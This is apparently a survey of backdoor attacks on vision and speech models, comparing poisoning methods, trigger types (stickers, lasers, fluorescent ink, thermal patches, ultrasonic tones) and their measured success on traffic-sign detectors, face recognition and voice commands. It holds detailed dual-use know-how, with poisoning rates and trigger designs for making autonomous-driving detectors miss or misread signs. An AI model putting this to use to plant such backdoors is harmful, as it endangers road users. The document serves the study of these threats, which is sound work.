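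Formally, the attacker has a source picture $S$ and a small picture $T$ that the network should receive, and looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that turns one into the other:

$$\min_{\Delta} \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

The condition says that no pixel of the shrunken picture may differ from $T$ by more than $\epsilon$.

In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues at Radboud University and the German Aerospace Centre tested backdoor attacks on the traffic sign dataset GTSRB. In their first experiment, they hid a yellow patch in pictures of all kinds of signs and relabelled them as 100 km/h signs. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time, and clean accuracy was 97.1%, almost the same as for a clean model. Anyone who checked would still see the false labels.

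Their clean-label version hides a green rectangle in pictures that really do show the target sign, so both the picture and the label look right. The result depends heavily on how much of the class the attacker alters:

| Share of the target class altered | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.9% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 79.3% | 96.5% |
| 30% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 97.0% |

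Altering 30% of this class changes only about 1% of the training set. The method does better than the stripes, probably because the scaling step hides the trigger from people, so the attacker can use a solid rectangle instead of a faint pattern. Reif and colleagues counted all test pictures, including the 3.6% that already show the target sign. This inflates the low rates a little (22.9% would be about 20% without those pictures) and barely affects the high ones.

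They also swapped two whole classes by hiding pictures of each class inside pictures of the other. The model then confused the two signs more than 98% of the time. This attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. It also lowered clean accuracy to 84.9%, so an ordinary test would reveal it.

The attacker has to know which scaling method and image sizes the developer uses. Reif and colleagues tested only nearest-neighbour scaling, the easiest to attack, because computing the attack takes much longer for methods that average many pixels. They also had to enlarge the GTSRB pictures to 800 by 800 pixels before they could hide anything in them. The attack is therefore hard to use against developers who train on small crops, as most users of GTSRB do.

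### Triggers tied to one class, colour or place

An attacker should be able to train a backdoor that responds to a particular sticker only on stop signs. A tester who tried the same sticker on a warning sign would see nothing unusual. In one of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues trained a network to read any digit carrying the trigger as the next digit up, so that 3 became 4 and 4 became 5. It gave the intended wrong answer more than 99% of the time, so a network can evidently combine the trigger with the rest of the picture. The stop sign models don't show whether a backdoor can be limited to one type of sign, because Gu and colleagues measured them only on stop signs.

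The best evidence on how a trigger's colour and position matter comes from a small test with real stickers by Reif and colleagues. The model with the yellow trigger did not respond to pink or green stickers but classified signs with a yellow sticker as 100 km/h from different distances and angles. The green trigger worked only if the sticker had nearly the trained shade and was roughly in the trained position. Reif and colleagues give no success rates for either trigger, so only the difference between the two is informative. That difference probably arose because they varied the yellow patch at random in shape, size, shade and position in the training data but kept the green one fixed.

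A narrowly defined trigger is less likely to appear by accident or during testing, but it is also harder to reproduce on a road, so an attacker has to trade concealment against reliability.

### Four goals against object detectors

An object detector gives an attacker more options than a classifier because it returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) defined four attack goals in *BadDet*: making the detector report an object that isn't there, misclassify one object, misclassify every object in the image, or miss an object. They tested attacks for each goal on Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector YOLOv3.

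To count successes, they had to decide when a predicted box matches an object. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes $A$ and $B$ share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A falsely detected or misclassified object counted only if its box had an IoU above 0.5 and the detector's confidence was above 0.5. An object counted as missed if the detector's confidence in its box fell below 0.5.

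The training pictures came from PASCAL VOC and COCO, two public collections of everyday photographs. The trigger was a semi-transparent chessboard pattern, and the target class was always "person". The ranges below cover both detectors and both collections. For the last column, the researchers took models that had been backdoored during training on COCO and fine-tuned them on clean pictures from PASCAL VOC.

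| Goal | Change to the training labels | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent an object | Add a "person" box around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| Rename one object | Change the class of the box with the trigger | 30% | 59–88% | 18% |
| Rename every object | Change all classes in a picture with one trigger | 30% | 47–76% | 14–15% |
| Make an object vanish | Delete the box of the person with the trigger | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

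Making the detector report an object that isn't there is easiest because it only has to learn the trigger as one more thing that looks like a person. To make a person vanish, it has to learn that a small pattern cancels all other evidence of that person. Clean models missed fewer than 5% of the objects with a trigger on them, so the pattern does not work simply by covering people up. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) describes a further difficulty in crowded pictures. Where two boxes overlap, a trigger inside one may also lie inside the other, and the detector has to learn to drop the first object and keep the second.

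These success rates are lower than those for sign classifiers, despite much higher poisoning rates. The success of the vanishing attack also depends on the class. When Chan and colleagues chose "sheep" instead of "person", they could poison only 1% of the pictures, because few contain sheep, and the success rate was 37%. Renaming mostly did not survive fine-tuning, which matters for a developer who starts from a downloaded model.

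Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, repeated the renaming attack on street pictures from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset and found a flaw in how researchers had counted successes. A detector can draw two boxes around one sign, and the earlier measure counted a success if either box had the false label, even if the other still had the true one. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the true label remained. The table gives both percentages for signs with a trigger in a fixed position.

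| Detector | BadDet: false label found | BadDet: true label still found | BadDet+: false label found | BadDet+: true label still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.3 | 34.5 | 96.4 | 6.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 85.7 | 97.8 | 4.1 |
| DINO | 94.1 | 5.8 | 95.7 | 2.0 |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6 | 3.1 | 92.0 | 7.5 |

With Faster R-CNN, the original attack mostly added a false detection alongside the correct one. A car would then receive both "stop" and "speed limit" for the same sign, and the outcome would depend on the software that chooses between them. Dunnett and colleagues attribute the difference between detectors to training. FCOS and Faster R-CNN train several predicted boxes on the same object, while DINO and YOLOv5 match each object to one box.

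Their own attack, BadDet+, changes the training program as well as the data. It adds a penalty for every predicted box that closely overlaps an object with the trigger and still has a high score $z$ for the object's true class:

$$\mathcal{P} = \sum -\log\left[1 - \sigma(z - \tau)\right], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The penalty becomes substantial around the threshold $\tau$. It is 0.007 for a score five units below $\tau$, 0.69 for a score at $\tau$, and 5.0 for a score five units above. The attacker adds $\lambda \mathcal{P}$ to the ordinary loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Once training has lowered the true class's score, the detector gives the object the wrong label if the attacker relabelled it, or misses the object if the attacker deleted its box.

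BadDet+ requires control of the training, so an attacker who only supplies data cannot use it. Dunnett and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 50% for their main results. On YOLOv5, the plain BadDet attack worked better than BadDet+.

The choice of measure matters even more for attacks that make signs vanish. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) poisoned 5% of COCO and reported that a detector's mean average precision on pictures with triggers was 10.6, compared with 35.2 for a clean model. This score summarizes performance across all classes, and it also falls when a detector draws duplicate or misplaced boxes. Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack and counted individual objects. On Faster R-CNN, only 44% of the objects had vanished, although the score fell to 3.8, low enough to suggest that nearly all of them had.

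They conclude that data poisoning alone is consistently unreliable for vanishing attacks, but their results on traffic signs are more mixed. Simply deleting the boxes of signs with a trigger made 4% of such signs vanish for Faster R-CNN, 59% for FCOS, 65% for YOLOv5 and 94% for DINO. BadDet+ reached at least 93% on all four. A data supplier's chances of success seem to depend on which detector the developer trains, which the supplier may not know.

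On traffic signs, moving the trigger from fixed to random positions lowered the success of the deletion attack on FCOS from 59% to 28%, and that of BadDet+ from 94% to 84%. Chan and colleagues had found that random positions made little difference on everyday photographs. The trigger's colour mattered little as long as training and test used the same one. With green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares, BadDet+ did at least as well as with the original blue in nearly every test.

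Later attacks go beyond the four goals. Cheng, Shen and colleagues point out in *ODSCAN* that a backdoor can also shift an object's bounding box to the wrong place. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes scene-level attacks, in which one backdoor causes the detector to mislabel objects, miss objects and detect nonexistent ones across the whole image at once.

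### What edited pictures leave out

Most of these tests used digital triggers. The same program often prepared both the training and the test images, so a high success rate mainly shows that the model recognises pixels very similar to those it was trained on.

Distance is the easiest gap to put into numbers. If a camera's picture is $W$ pixels wide and covers an angle $\theta$, an object of width $w$ at distance $d$ fills about

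$$n = \frac{W}{2\tan(\theta/2)} \cdot \frac{w}{d}$$

pixels. Take a camera with 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees and a Post-it note 7.6 cm wide. At 10 metres the note is about 13 pixels wide, and at 40 metres about 3. Dunnett and colleagues left out triggers smaller than 4 pixels, which for this camera means any note more than about 32 metres away. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 2.3 seconds. Their results therefore say nothing about the earlier part of the approach, when the car may already have recognised the sign and stored it.

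Viewing angle changes the apparent shape of a physical trigger. A square note on a sign turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide as it is tall, but Gu and colleagues' program always pasted a full square. Similarly, when a car moves during the exposure, the sign and anything stuck to it blur together, but a pasted trigger keeps sharp edges even on a blurred sign.

Lighting may be the worst problem for triggers that depend on colour. A camera records a real yellow square as brown in shadow and nearly white in glare, but a square pasted in with software has the same pixel values in any light. An attacker can partly prepare for this by varying the trigger during training, as Reif and colleagues did with their yellow patch, but random changes made in software may not match what a camera records. When Dunnett and colleagues moved from edited pictures to photographs of signs with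 real blue squares, the share of signs that BadDet+ hid from Faster R-CNN fell from 95% to 62%.

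## Tests with real cameras, objects and light

Several research groups have photographed or filmed real triggers to test whether a backdoor still works through a camera. In face recognition, almost every object they tried activated the backdoor. With traffic signs, success depends on the detector and on whether the attacker wants it to misread signs or miss them.

### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing seven ordinary objects as triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos (one outlined, one filled in), white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 pictures with a phone, indoors and outdoors, including 535 without a trigger.

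The attacker in this study supplies training photographs with false labels but does not control the training. For each object, the researchers took some of the photographs that show it and labelled them all with the name of one volunteer, no matter who was wearing it. They then fine-tuned three networks that already recognised faces. With about 430 clean training photographs, a poisoning rate of 25% requires only about 140 poisoned ones.

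The table shows the attack success rate at this poisoning rate, with clean accuracy in brackets. Both are percentages averaged over ten runs, each with a different volunteer as the target.

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 (98) | 96 (90) | 98 (90) |
| Sunglasses | 100 (100) | 94 (99) | 100 (100) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 (99) | 95 (92) | 99 (90) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 (99) | 95 (93) | 99 (90) |
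| White tape | 98 (98) | 81 (94) | 95 (97) |
| Bandana | 98 (100) | 98 (94) | 99 (100) |
| Earrings | 69 (92) | 85 (63) | 58 (89) |

Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible. This fits the VGG16 results for every object except the earrings, but DenseNet's clean accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points with five of the other six objects. Without a backdoor, DenseNet had identified every clean photograph, so a user who tested the backdoored model on their own pictures might well notice the drop.

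The success rates apparently include photographs of the target, since a network without a backdoor already scores 10%. Leaving out those photographs would lower the 58% for earrings on ResNet50 to about 53% and barely change the highest figures.

A more serious limitation is that the test closely resembles the training. Both used the same ten people and the same phone, and the researchers chose at random which photographs with a trigger went into training. The training and test sets could therefore contain nearly identical pictures. Most of the photographs are well-lit headshots taken from the front, an easier view than a road camera usually gets.

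The attack still worked on a more demanding training set, which mixed the ten volunteers with 65 public figures. The researchers chose one of the public figures as the target, so the attacker had no pictures of the target. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but dot stickers fell to 85% and white tape to 68%. In a small separate test, a yellow smiley sticker on objects from nine classes worked more than 90% of the time once the poisoning rate reached 10%.

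The researchers imitated a poor camera in software by blurring and compressing the test photographs and adding noise to them. The backdoors triggered by sunglasses and bandanas kept working even when the network began to misidentify people in pictures without a trigger. With some smaller objects, the attack success rate and the clean accuracy fell together.

An earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its abstract describes physical backdoors as much harder to carry out than the literature suggested, and reports that most triggers had false positives, meaning other objects also set off the backdoor. If any dark glasses work as well as the attacker's chosen pair, for example, the network will misidentify people before the attacker uses the backdoor, and its owner may investigate.

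### Why the earrings failed

Earrings are about as large as some of the objects that worked as triggers, but they hang beside the face. Wenger and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the network's answer and found that the network relied on features in the middle of the face, even in pictures with earrings.

They then used editing software to move the earrings and trained new networks for each position. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with the earrings on the face and 69% with them off it. Objects that normally work were also less effective off the face. The success rate fell from 98% to 72% for the bandana and from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses.

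Fine-tuning probably contributes to this. The researchers retrained only the last two layers, so the backdoor had to rely on whatever the earlier layers already detected, and those layers had learned to tell faces apart. If sign classifiers behave the same way, a sticker in the middle of a sign should work better than one near the edge. A sticker on the post would have no effect on a classifier that receives tightly cropped images of signs.

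### Signs filmed from moving cars

An attacker could save time by editing the trigger into existing photographs. Wenger and colleagues tested this by pasting images of sunglasses and bandanas onto clean photographs of faces and training on the edited photographs. Real sunglasses and bandanas then set off the backdoor about as often as edited ones.

For *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) filmed traffic signs and vehicles from moving cars and drones, with real objects as triggers, and ran several kinds of detector on the videos. According to their abstract, poisoning with edited pictures works on classifiers but is not effective against detectors in the real world.

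Dunnett and colleagues therefore developed a method called MORPHING, which adds extra objects to the training pictures, whereas the usual attack edits a trigger onto an object already there. The attacker starts with a separate collection of pictures of real triggers. A program divides each training picture into a grid and, with a set probability, pastes an object with a trigger into each empty cell. The detector thus learns from photographed triggers with real light and shadow on them. However, the method needs the extra collection and training pictures with enough empty space.

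On their project page, Doan and colleagues show a detector misclassifying eight kinds of sign, including "stop", "give way" and "80 km/h", as "110 km/h" when the trigger is present. In another video it classifies cars as motorcycles, and in others it fails to detect signs.

Doan and colleagues released their footage, which let others check the claim. Dunnett and colleagues trained four detectors on street pictures with blue squares edited in, then tested them on similar edited pictures and on the filmed signs, which carry real blue squares. They compared MORPHING with BadDet, the older attack that only edits in the trigger and changes the label. The table shows how often, in per cent, each detector reported the false label.

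| Detector | BadDet, edited | BadDet, filmed | MORPHING, edited | MORPHING, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.3 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 76.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 94.1 | 70.6 | 75.7 |
| DINO | 94.1 | 79.8 | 22.3 | 42.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6 | 82.1 | 66.4 | 73.7 |

BadDet did worse on filmed signs with all four detectors, as Doan and colleagues would predict, but it still succeeded about 80% of the time or more. MORPHING did better on filmed signs with all four, as one would expect of a method that trains on pictures of real triggers, but it never matched BadDet, the simpler attack.

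The detectors also gave some filmed signs both the true and the false label. Under the BadDet attack, Faster R-CNN still found the true label on 99% of the filmed signs, and FCOS on 81%. DINO and YOLOv5 found it only 22% of the time, so the edited training pictures did produce a working physical backdoor in those two models.

Attacks that make the detector miss signs lost much more of their effectiveness. The next table shows the percentage of signs missed under the plain attack, in which the attacker only deletes the boxes of signs with a trigger, and under BadDet+, which also changes the training program.

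| Detector | Boxes deleted, edited | Boxes deleted, filmed | BadDet+, edited | BadDet+, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0 | 14.5 | 93.8 | 59.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2 | 0.5 | 94.9 | 62.0 |
| DINO | 94.4 | 70.3 | 97.8 | 85.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1 | 35.5 | 93.0 | 65.6 |

MORPHING made the detectors miss between 8% and 55% of the filmed signs. It beat plain deletion on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, did about as well on FCOS and did worse on DINO. As a control, the 0.5% for Faster R-CNN shows that a blue square alone almost never makes this detector miss a real sign, so the 62% with BadDet+ must come from the backdoor.

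*Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* claims that its vanishing attack, which shrinks bounding boxes to nothing instead of deleting them, also works in physical settings. When Dunnett and colleagues retested the attack, it hid 15% of the filmed signs from FCOS, 27% from DINO, 38% from YOLOv5 and almost none from Faster R-CNN.

These results support Doan and colleagues' findings on vanishing signs but, for at least some detectors, contradict their findings on misread signs. The retest was not neutral, because Dunnett and colleagues were promoting a competing attack and adapted MORPHING's vanishing version to hide any sign instead of one chosen class. MORPHING may also do better on training pictures with more empty space.

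The filmed signs also come from a different dataset than the edited ones, with other roads and cameras, so a detector may do worse on them for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. A cleaner test would be to film each sign without a trigger, edit a blue square into half of the footage, and compare the edited footage with footage of the same sign carrying a real square.

### Why faces and signs gave different results

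Trigger size probably explains much of the disagreement. Sunglasses cover a large part of a headshot, and a face classifier always receives the face at about the same size. Dunnett and colleagues scaled each edited square to a tenth of the sign's shorter side and capped it at 24 pixels. As a car approaches a real sign, a square on it can grow well beyond 24 pixels in the camera image.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, measured how changing a trigger's size affects an attack. They trained a detector called DETR on pictures with a 50-pixel pattern pasted over the top left corner, then varied the pattern's size in the test pictures. The attack succeeded 87% of the time at 50 pixels, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. An object looks a fifth as wide from five times the distance, so a backdoor trained on a trigger as it appears from 10 metres would probably fail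 at 50 metres.

The trigger's position mattered just as much. The researchers tested small patterns of up to 40 pixels at 144 places across the picture, and the average success rate was only about 4%. When they alternated between two positions during training, the average for a 50-pixel pattern rose from 5.9% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the positions. Testing the trigger only where it was during training does not reveal this dependence on position. On COCO, for example, a BadNets-style attack made objects vanish 97% of the time at the trained position but 16% on average across the picture.

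Their solution is to vary the training pictures more, by photographing a mug from many sides and pasting these views in at random sizes and positions. They report that this improved the average success rate across positions by 70.81%. The mug is real, but software inserted it into existing photographs, so this figure reflects changes in size, angle and position but not shadow, glare or blur. The attacker also needs full control of the training, with poisoning rates of 30% for misclassification and 70% for vanishing.

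### T-shirts, cones and mud

A person can carry a trigger into view without touching a sign or a car. In an early test, researchers bought a T-shirt at a market and trained three detectors, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, to miss anyone near it. They filmed 19 videos at varying distances, angles and light levels, with people moving so that the fabric creased. In most videos, the attack succeeded close to 100% of the time. When the victim fine-tuned a backdoored CenterNet model instead of using it directly, the attack's average success rate was 78%.

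For *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) assembled about 11,800 images and video frames with T-shirts and hats as triggers, because no suitable public collection existed. Such a collection takes a lot of time to film and label, which helps explain why there are so few camera tests.

The T-shirt worked far better as a trigger than the blue squares, which were used to make signs vanish. It fills much more of the picture than a small square on a sign, and the detector learned it from footage of the real shirt. The two triggers also hid different things, so the gap between the figures doesn't show the effect of the trigger alone.

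Dunnett and colleagues also mention an attack that used a basketball as the trigger. The attack's developers varied the ball's appearance in the training pictures after finding that fixed patterns rarely worked in real scenes.

Researchers have also used traffic cones and spots of mud to attack lane detection, the software that finds painted lines so that a car can stay between them. Cones have a fixed shape and plausibly stand beside a road, but they are also common on roads where there is no attack, so an attacker would need an unusual arrangement of them to avoid accidental activation. Mud has no fixed shape, so the model has to learn a looser pattern of dark spots, and ordinary dirt on the road or lens could activate the backdoor. Both are natural triggers, so their presence is easy to explain away afterwards, but it is hard for the attacker to control when they activate the backdoor.

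### Arrangements of objects

An attacker can reduce accidental activation by using the relation between two objects as the trigger. For example, the backdoor might activate only when a person stands at a particular distance from a bicycle. *CIS-BA* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for linking one trigger to one object and then trying to simulate every way that trigger might appear to a camera. A geometric relation can stay the same even when the light or the objects' colours change.

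The same paper describes an attack triggered by the angle of an object. It notes that only a few kinds of object can tilt in reality. A sign can lean, but a car usually lies on its side only after an accident.

*Phantom* exploits a step called non-maximum suppression. Many detectors first draw several overlapping boxes around an object, then keep the one with the highest score and discard the others. When two real objects interact, their boxes overlap too, so a backdoor that changes the scores at that moment can make the software discard a box it should have kept. According to the abstract, the attack makes objects appear, vanish, move or change class, and remains effective in physical environments.

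These triggers contain no suspicious patch, so they are hard to find by looking for one. They also require the attacker to arrange a scene. On a road, two objects that have the right spacing from one camera position may appear to touch from another, and the view is right for only a few seconds.

### Triggers that switch on and off

A sticker stays on the sign until someone removes it, so it affects every passing car with the backdoor and leaves evidence. An attacker has more control over when a light or heat trigger is present, but both kinds have physical limits that don't show up in tests with digitally pasted patterns.

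The LaserGuider attack uses laser spots on traffic signs as backdoor triggers. Its developers report success rates above 90% with three different laser triggers. An attacker can project the spot from far away because a laser beam spreads very little. With a typical spread of one milliradian, the spot widens by only 5 centimetres over 50 metres.

Sunlight is the main obstacle. A 5-milliwatt green pointer that lights a spot 5 centimetres wide delivers

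$$\frac{0.005\ \text{W}}{\pi\,(0.025\ \text{m})^2} \approx 2.5\ \text{W/m}^2$$

Direct sunlight delivers very roughly 130 watts per square metre in the green part of the spectrum, so the laser would brighten the spot by only about 2%. That would hardly show on camera, though the same spot could be obvious in shade or at night. A success rate for a laser trigger is therefore hard to interpret unless the brightness of the scene is also reported. The attacker also has to hold the beam steady on a small target.

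**Fluorescent ink.** In FIGhost, the attacker marks a sign with ink that is invisible in normal light and glows under an ultraviolet lamp. The ink absorbs ultraviolet light and gives off part of the energy as visible light. The energy of one unit of light, a photon, depends on its wavelength $\lambda$:

$$E = \frac{hc}{\lambda} \approx \frac{1240}{\lambda\ \text{in nanometres}}\ \text{electronvolts}$$

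The ink absorbs ultraviolet light at 365 nanometres (3.4 electronvolts per photon), emits green light at 520 nanometres (2.4 electronvolts per photon), and turns the difference into heat. The glow stops almost at once when the lamp goes off, so the sign looks normal again by the time anyone inspects it.

The physical test used 104 images, a 120-watt lamp and a distance of 5 metres. Even if the attack had succeeded on all 104 images, its true success rate could plausibly have been as low as 97%, assuming the images were independent. Several pictures of one sign in one place provide less evidence than the same number of independent images. Distance also limits the lamp, which without a lens to focus it delivers only a sixteenth as much light to a sign at 20 metres as to one at 5.

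FIGhost reports that the ink also worked on vision-language models, which take a picture with a question and reply in words. Such a model has no fixed list of sign classes, so the attacker has to teach it a false sentence, and the tester has to decide which sentences count as naming the wrong sign. Success rates for these models are therefore not directly comparable with those for a detector.

**A filter on the lens.** A coloured filter changes the whole picture at once. If $I_c$ is the brightness of a pixel in colour channel $c$ and the filter lets through a share $t_c$ of that colour, the camera records

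$$I'_c = t_c \, I_c$$

The model could learn the filter's tint as its trigger, but most cameras correct their colours automatically. One simple correction scales each colour channel until all channels have the same average brightness. This cancels the tint, apart from extra noise, because the filter multiplies every pixel in a channel by the same number. Whether the trigger reaches the model therefore depends on the camera's software. The attacker also needs access to the camera, and with that access could cover the lens instead.

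**Temperature.** Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off. The total power from each square metre of a surface is

$$P = \varepsilon \sigma T^4$$

where $T$ is the temperature above absolute zero, $\sigma$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, describes the material. A patch at 40 °C gives off about 30% more than the same patch at 20 °C, although the two look identical to the eye. Polished metal has a very low $\varepsilon$ and mostly reflects the heat of its surroundings, so the choice of material matters as well.

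Researchers who tested a backdoor attack on a thermal-image object detector found that temperature affected the attack more than the trigger's size or how well it was hidden. The attack succeeded up to 98% of the time on edited thermal images, and they also tested it with a thermal camera at a traffic junction and in a car park. One version affects only the object that carries the trigger, while another affects every object of a chosen class within some distance of it, so a warm patch on one parked car could change how the detector labels nearby cars. A hot day or a recently used engine may hide the temperature contrast that the backdoor depends on.

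**Reflective material.** A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their return. It also records how strong each return is. For a matt surface that fills the beam, this strength follows

$$I \propto \frac{\rho \cos\alpha}{d^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light that the surface reflects, $\alpha$ is the angle at which the beam hits it and $d$ is its distance. Someone who edits a trigger into LiDAR data by adding points of constant strength ignores all three, so the model learns something that no real object produces.

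The MOBA attack (2026) addresses this with a trigger made of titanium dioxide, the white pigment in most paint, chosen because it scatters light strongly in all directions and withstands the weather. Its developers simulated how the material's reflection changes with distance and trained the model on the simulated returns. They report a success rate of 93.5%, over 41% better than earlier methods, and also attacked systems that combine LiDAR with a camera. But white paint is very common on roads, so the trigger's shape and position have to distinguish it from lane markings and white vans.

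### How the camera tests compare

| Trigger | Images or videos | Distance and movement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-it note on a stop sign | 1 photograph | Still | 1 of 1 |
| Six objects worn on the face | About 240 test photographs per object | Headshots, still | 81–100% |
| Earrings | About 240 test photographs | Headshots, still | 58–85% |
| Blue squares on signs, misread after BadDet | Road footage | Changing distance, moving camera | 80–94% |
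| Blue squares on signs, misread after MORPHING | The same footage | Changing distance, moving camera | 42–77% |
| Blue squares on signs, missed after box deletion | The same footage | Changing distance, moving camera | 0.5–70% |
| Blue squares on signs, missed after BadDet+ | The same footage | Changing distance, moving camera | 60–85% |
| T-shirt that hides people | 19 videos | Several distances, moving people | Close to 100% in most videos |
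| Ink under ultraviolet light | 104 images | 5 metres | Reported to work on detectors and vision-language models |

The ranges of success rates cover different models, and they are wide where researchers tested several. In attacks that make signs vanish, the choice of detector mattered more than anything the attacker could vary by changing only the data. The rates also count single pictures or signs in single frames. An 80% success rate in video could mean that the attack fails in every fifth frame, or that it always works beyond 10 metres and fails closer up. These two patterns would affect a tracker very differently.

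### Speed, rain and production cameras

Researchers have filmed from moving cars, but they rarely separate the effect of speed from that of distance. Speed matters because the picture moves while the shutter is open. Take a sign that stands $x$ metres to the side of the car's path and $d$ metres ahead. If the car travels at speed $v$ and the exposure lasts $t$ seconds, the sign smears sideways by about

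$$b = \frac{f\,x\,v\,t}{d^2}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The camera from the earlier example, with 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees, has an $f$ of about 1,660. At 50 km/h, with a sign 3 metres to the side and an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the smear is 7 pixels at 10 metres. A Post-it note is only 13 pixels wide at that distance. At 100 km/h the smear is 14 pixels, more than the whole note.

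At 40 metres the smear is less than half a pixel, but the note is only 3 pixels wide. A small sticker is therefore large and sharp enough only along a limited stretch of road. Bright sunlight lengthens this stretch because the camera needs a much shorter exposure, while dusk shortens it. A larger trigger avoids part of the problem but is easier for people to notice.

None of the success rates above was measured separately in rain. Drops on the windscreen distort small shapes, a wet sign reflects headlights, and paper stickers soften or fall off. Blurring a test picture in software reproduces little of this. Rain also makes models without a backdoor less accurate, so a useful test would measure how often the detector misreads the same wet sign when it has no trigger on it.

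Unlike phone cameras, some driver-assistance cameras measure only red light and overall brightness, because this works better in the dark. Such a camera has difficulty telling blue from green, so a backdoor triggered by a blue square might fail to activate, or might activate on a green square. An attacker would avoid this by training the model on pictures from the same camera. A supplier of the car's model could probably get those pictures, but someone who publishes a general model online usually can't know which camera the buyer will use.

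## Experiments on voice command recognition, in software and over the air

Rain sounds, clicks, ultrasonic tones and angry voices have all worked as triggers for speech classifiers in software experiments. Far fewer researchers have tested triggers over the air, by playing them through a loudspeaker and recording them with the target's own microphone. Their results range from success in over 99% of cases to failure whenever somebody was talking.

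### Added sounds and changed voices

In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) divide audio triggers into disturbances of the signal and changes to a component of the voice, such as its pitch, rhythm or timbre. Timbre is what makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch.

Most disturbances are added sounds. If $x_n$ is the $n$-th number in the recording and $\delta_n$ the $n$-th number in the trigger, the altered recording is

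$$x'_n = x_n + \alpha\,\delta_n$$

where $\alpha$ sets the trigger's volume. In the spectrogram, the trigger's pattern then lies on top of the speech. A steady tone draws a thin horizontal line. A click draws a vertical one, because it lasts only an instant but contains many pitches at once. Rain covers the whole picture with a haze. A network can learn any of these in much the same way as it learns a sticker on a sign.

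Changing the voice adds no extra mark to the spectrogram. A spoken vowel appears there as evenly spaced horizontal lines, at the pitch of the voice and its multiples. For a voice at 120 hertz (vibrations per second), the lines are at 120, 240, 360 and so on. Raising the pitch by $k$ semitones multiplies all of these by $2^{k/12}$, so five semitones move them to about 160, 320 and 481 hertz. Changing the timbre alters which lines are strong but not their positions, and changing the rhythm stretches or compresses the spectrogram along the time axis.

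Some triggers fall between these groups. Reverb and chorus, two effects from music production, alter the whole recording without adding a separate sound. Huang and colleagues count them as disturbances.

Outside the laboratory, an attacker can play a trigger sound while someone else is talking, but can't change that person's voice as it travels through the air. To use a changed voice as the trigger, the attacker has to play the entire command themselves or edit the recording after the microphone has captured it.

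### A tone above human hearing

In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) used a pure 21 kHz tone, just above the range of human hearing, as the backdoor trigger. Their attacker contributes a few recordings with false labels to the training data and knows nothing about the network or the training program.

The researchers used two subsets of Speech Commands, excluding clips shorter than a second. One had 10 words and 21,312 recordings, and the other had 30 words and 58,252 recordings. The original recordings have 16,000 samples per second, too few to represent the tone, so the researchers first converted them to 44,100. They then reduced each spectrogram to 40 frequency bands, narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, and computed a standard set of features called MFCCs from these bands.

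Three networks were trained on the resulting data. Two, with about 285,000 and 6 million weights, were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across their input. The third, with about 181,000 weights, combined an LSTM, which processes a recording step by step, with an attention layer that determines which moments count most.

In the main experiments on the convolutional networks, the researchers altered at most 80 training recordings, or 0.59% of the smaller training set and 0.21% of the larger. They relabelled these "off" in the ten-word version and "on" in the other. They varied the length of the tone from 20 milliseconds to one second, placed it at the beginning, middle or end of the clip, and also tried splitting it into five pieces spread throughout. They ran each experiment 15 times.

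Longer tones worked better, and long ones had high success rates with only 20 altered recordings. A 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the clip needed about 200. The middle was the worst position for the smaller convolutional network, probably because the spoken word is there. Splitting a short tone into pieces helped because the pieces covered more time steps of the spectrogram. The best combinations reached a 100% success rate.

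The LSTM was harder to attack. Its attention layer still did not respond to the 20-millisecond tone after training on 200 altered recordings. A one-second tone worked much better, and because the tone is inaudible, an attacker has little reason to keep it short.

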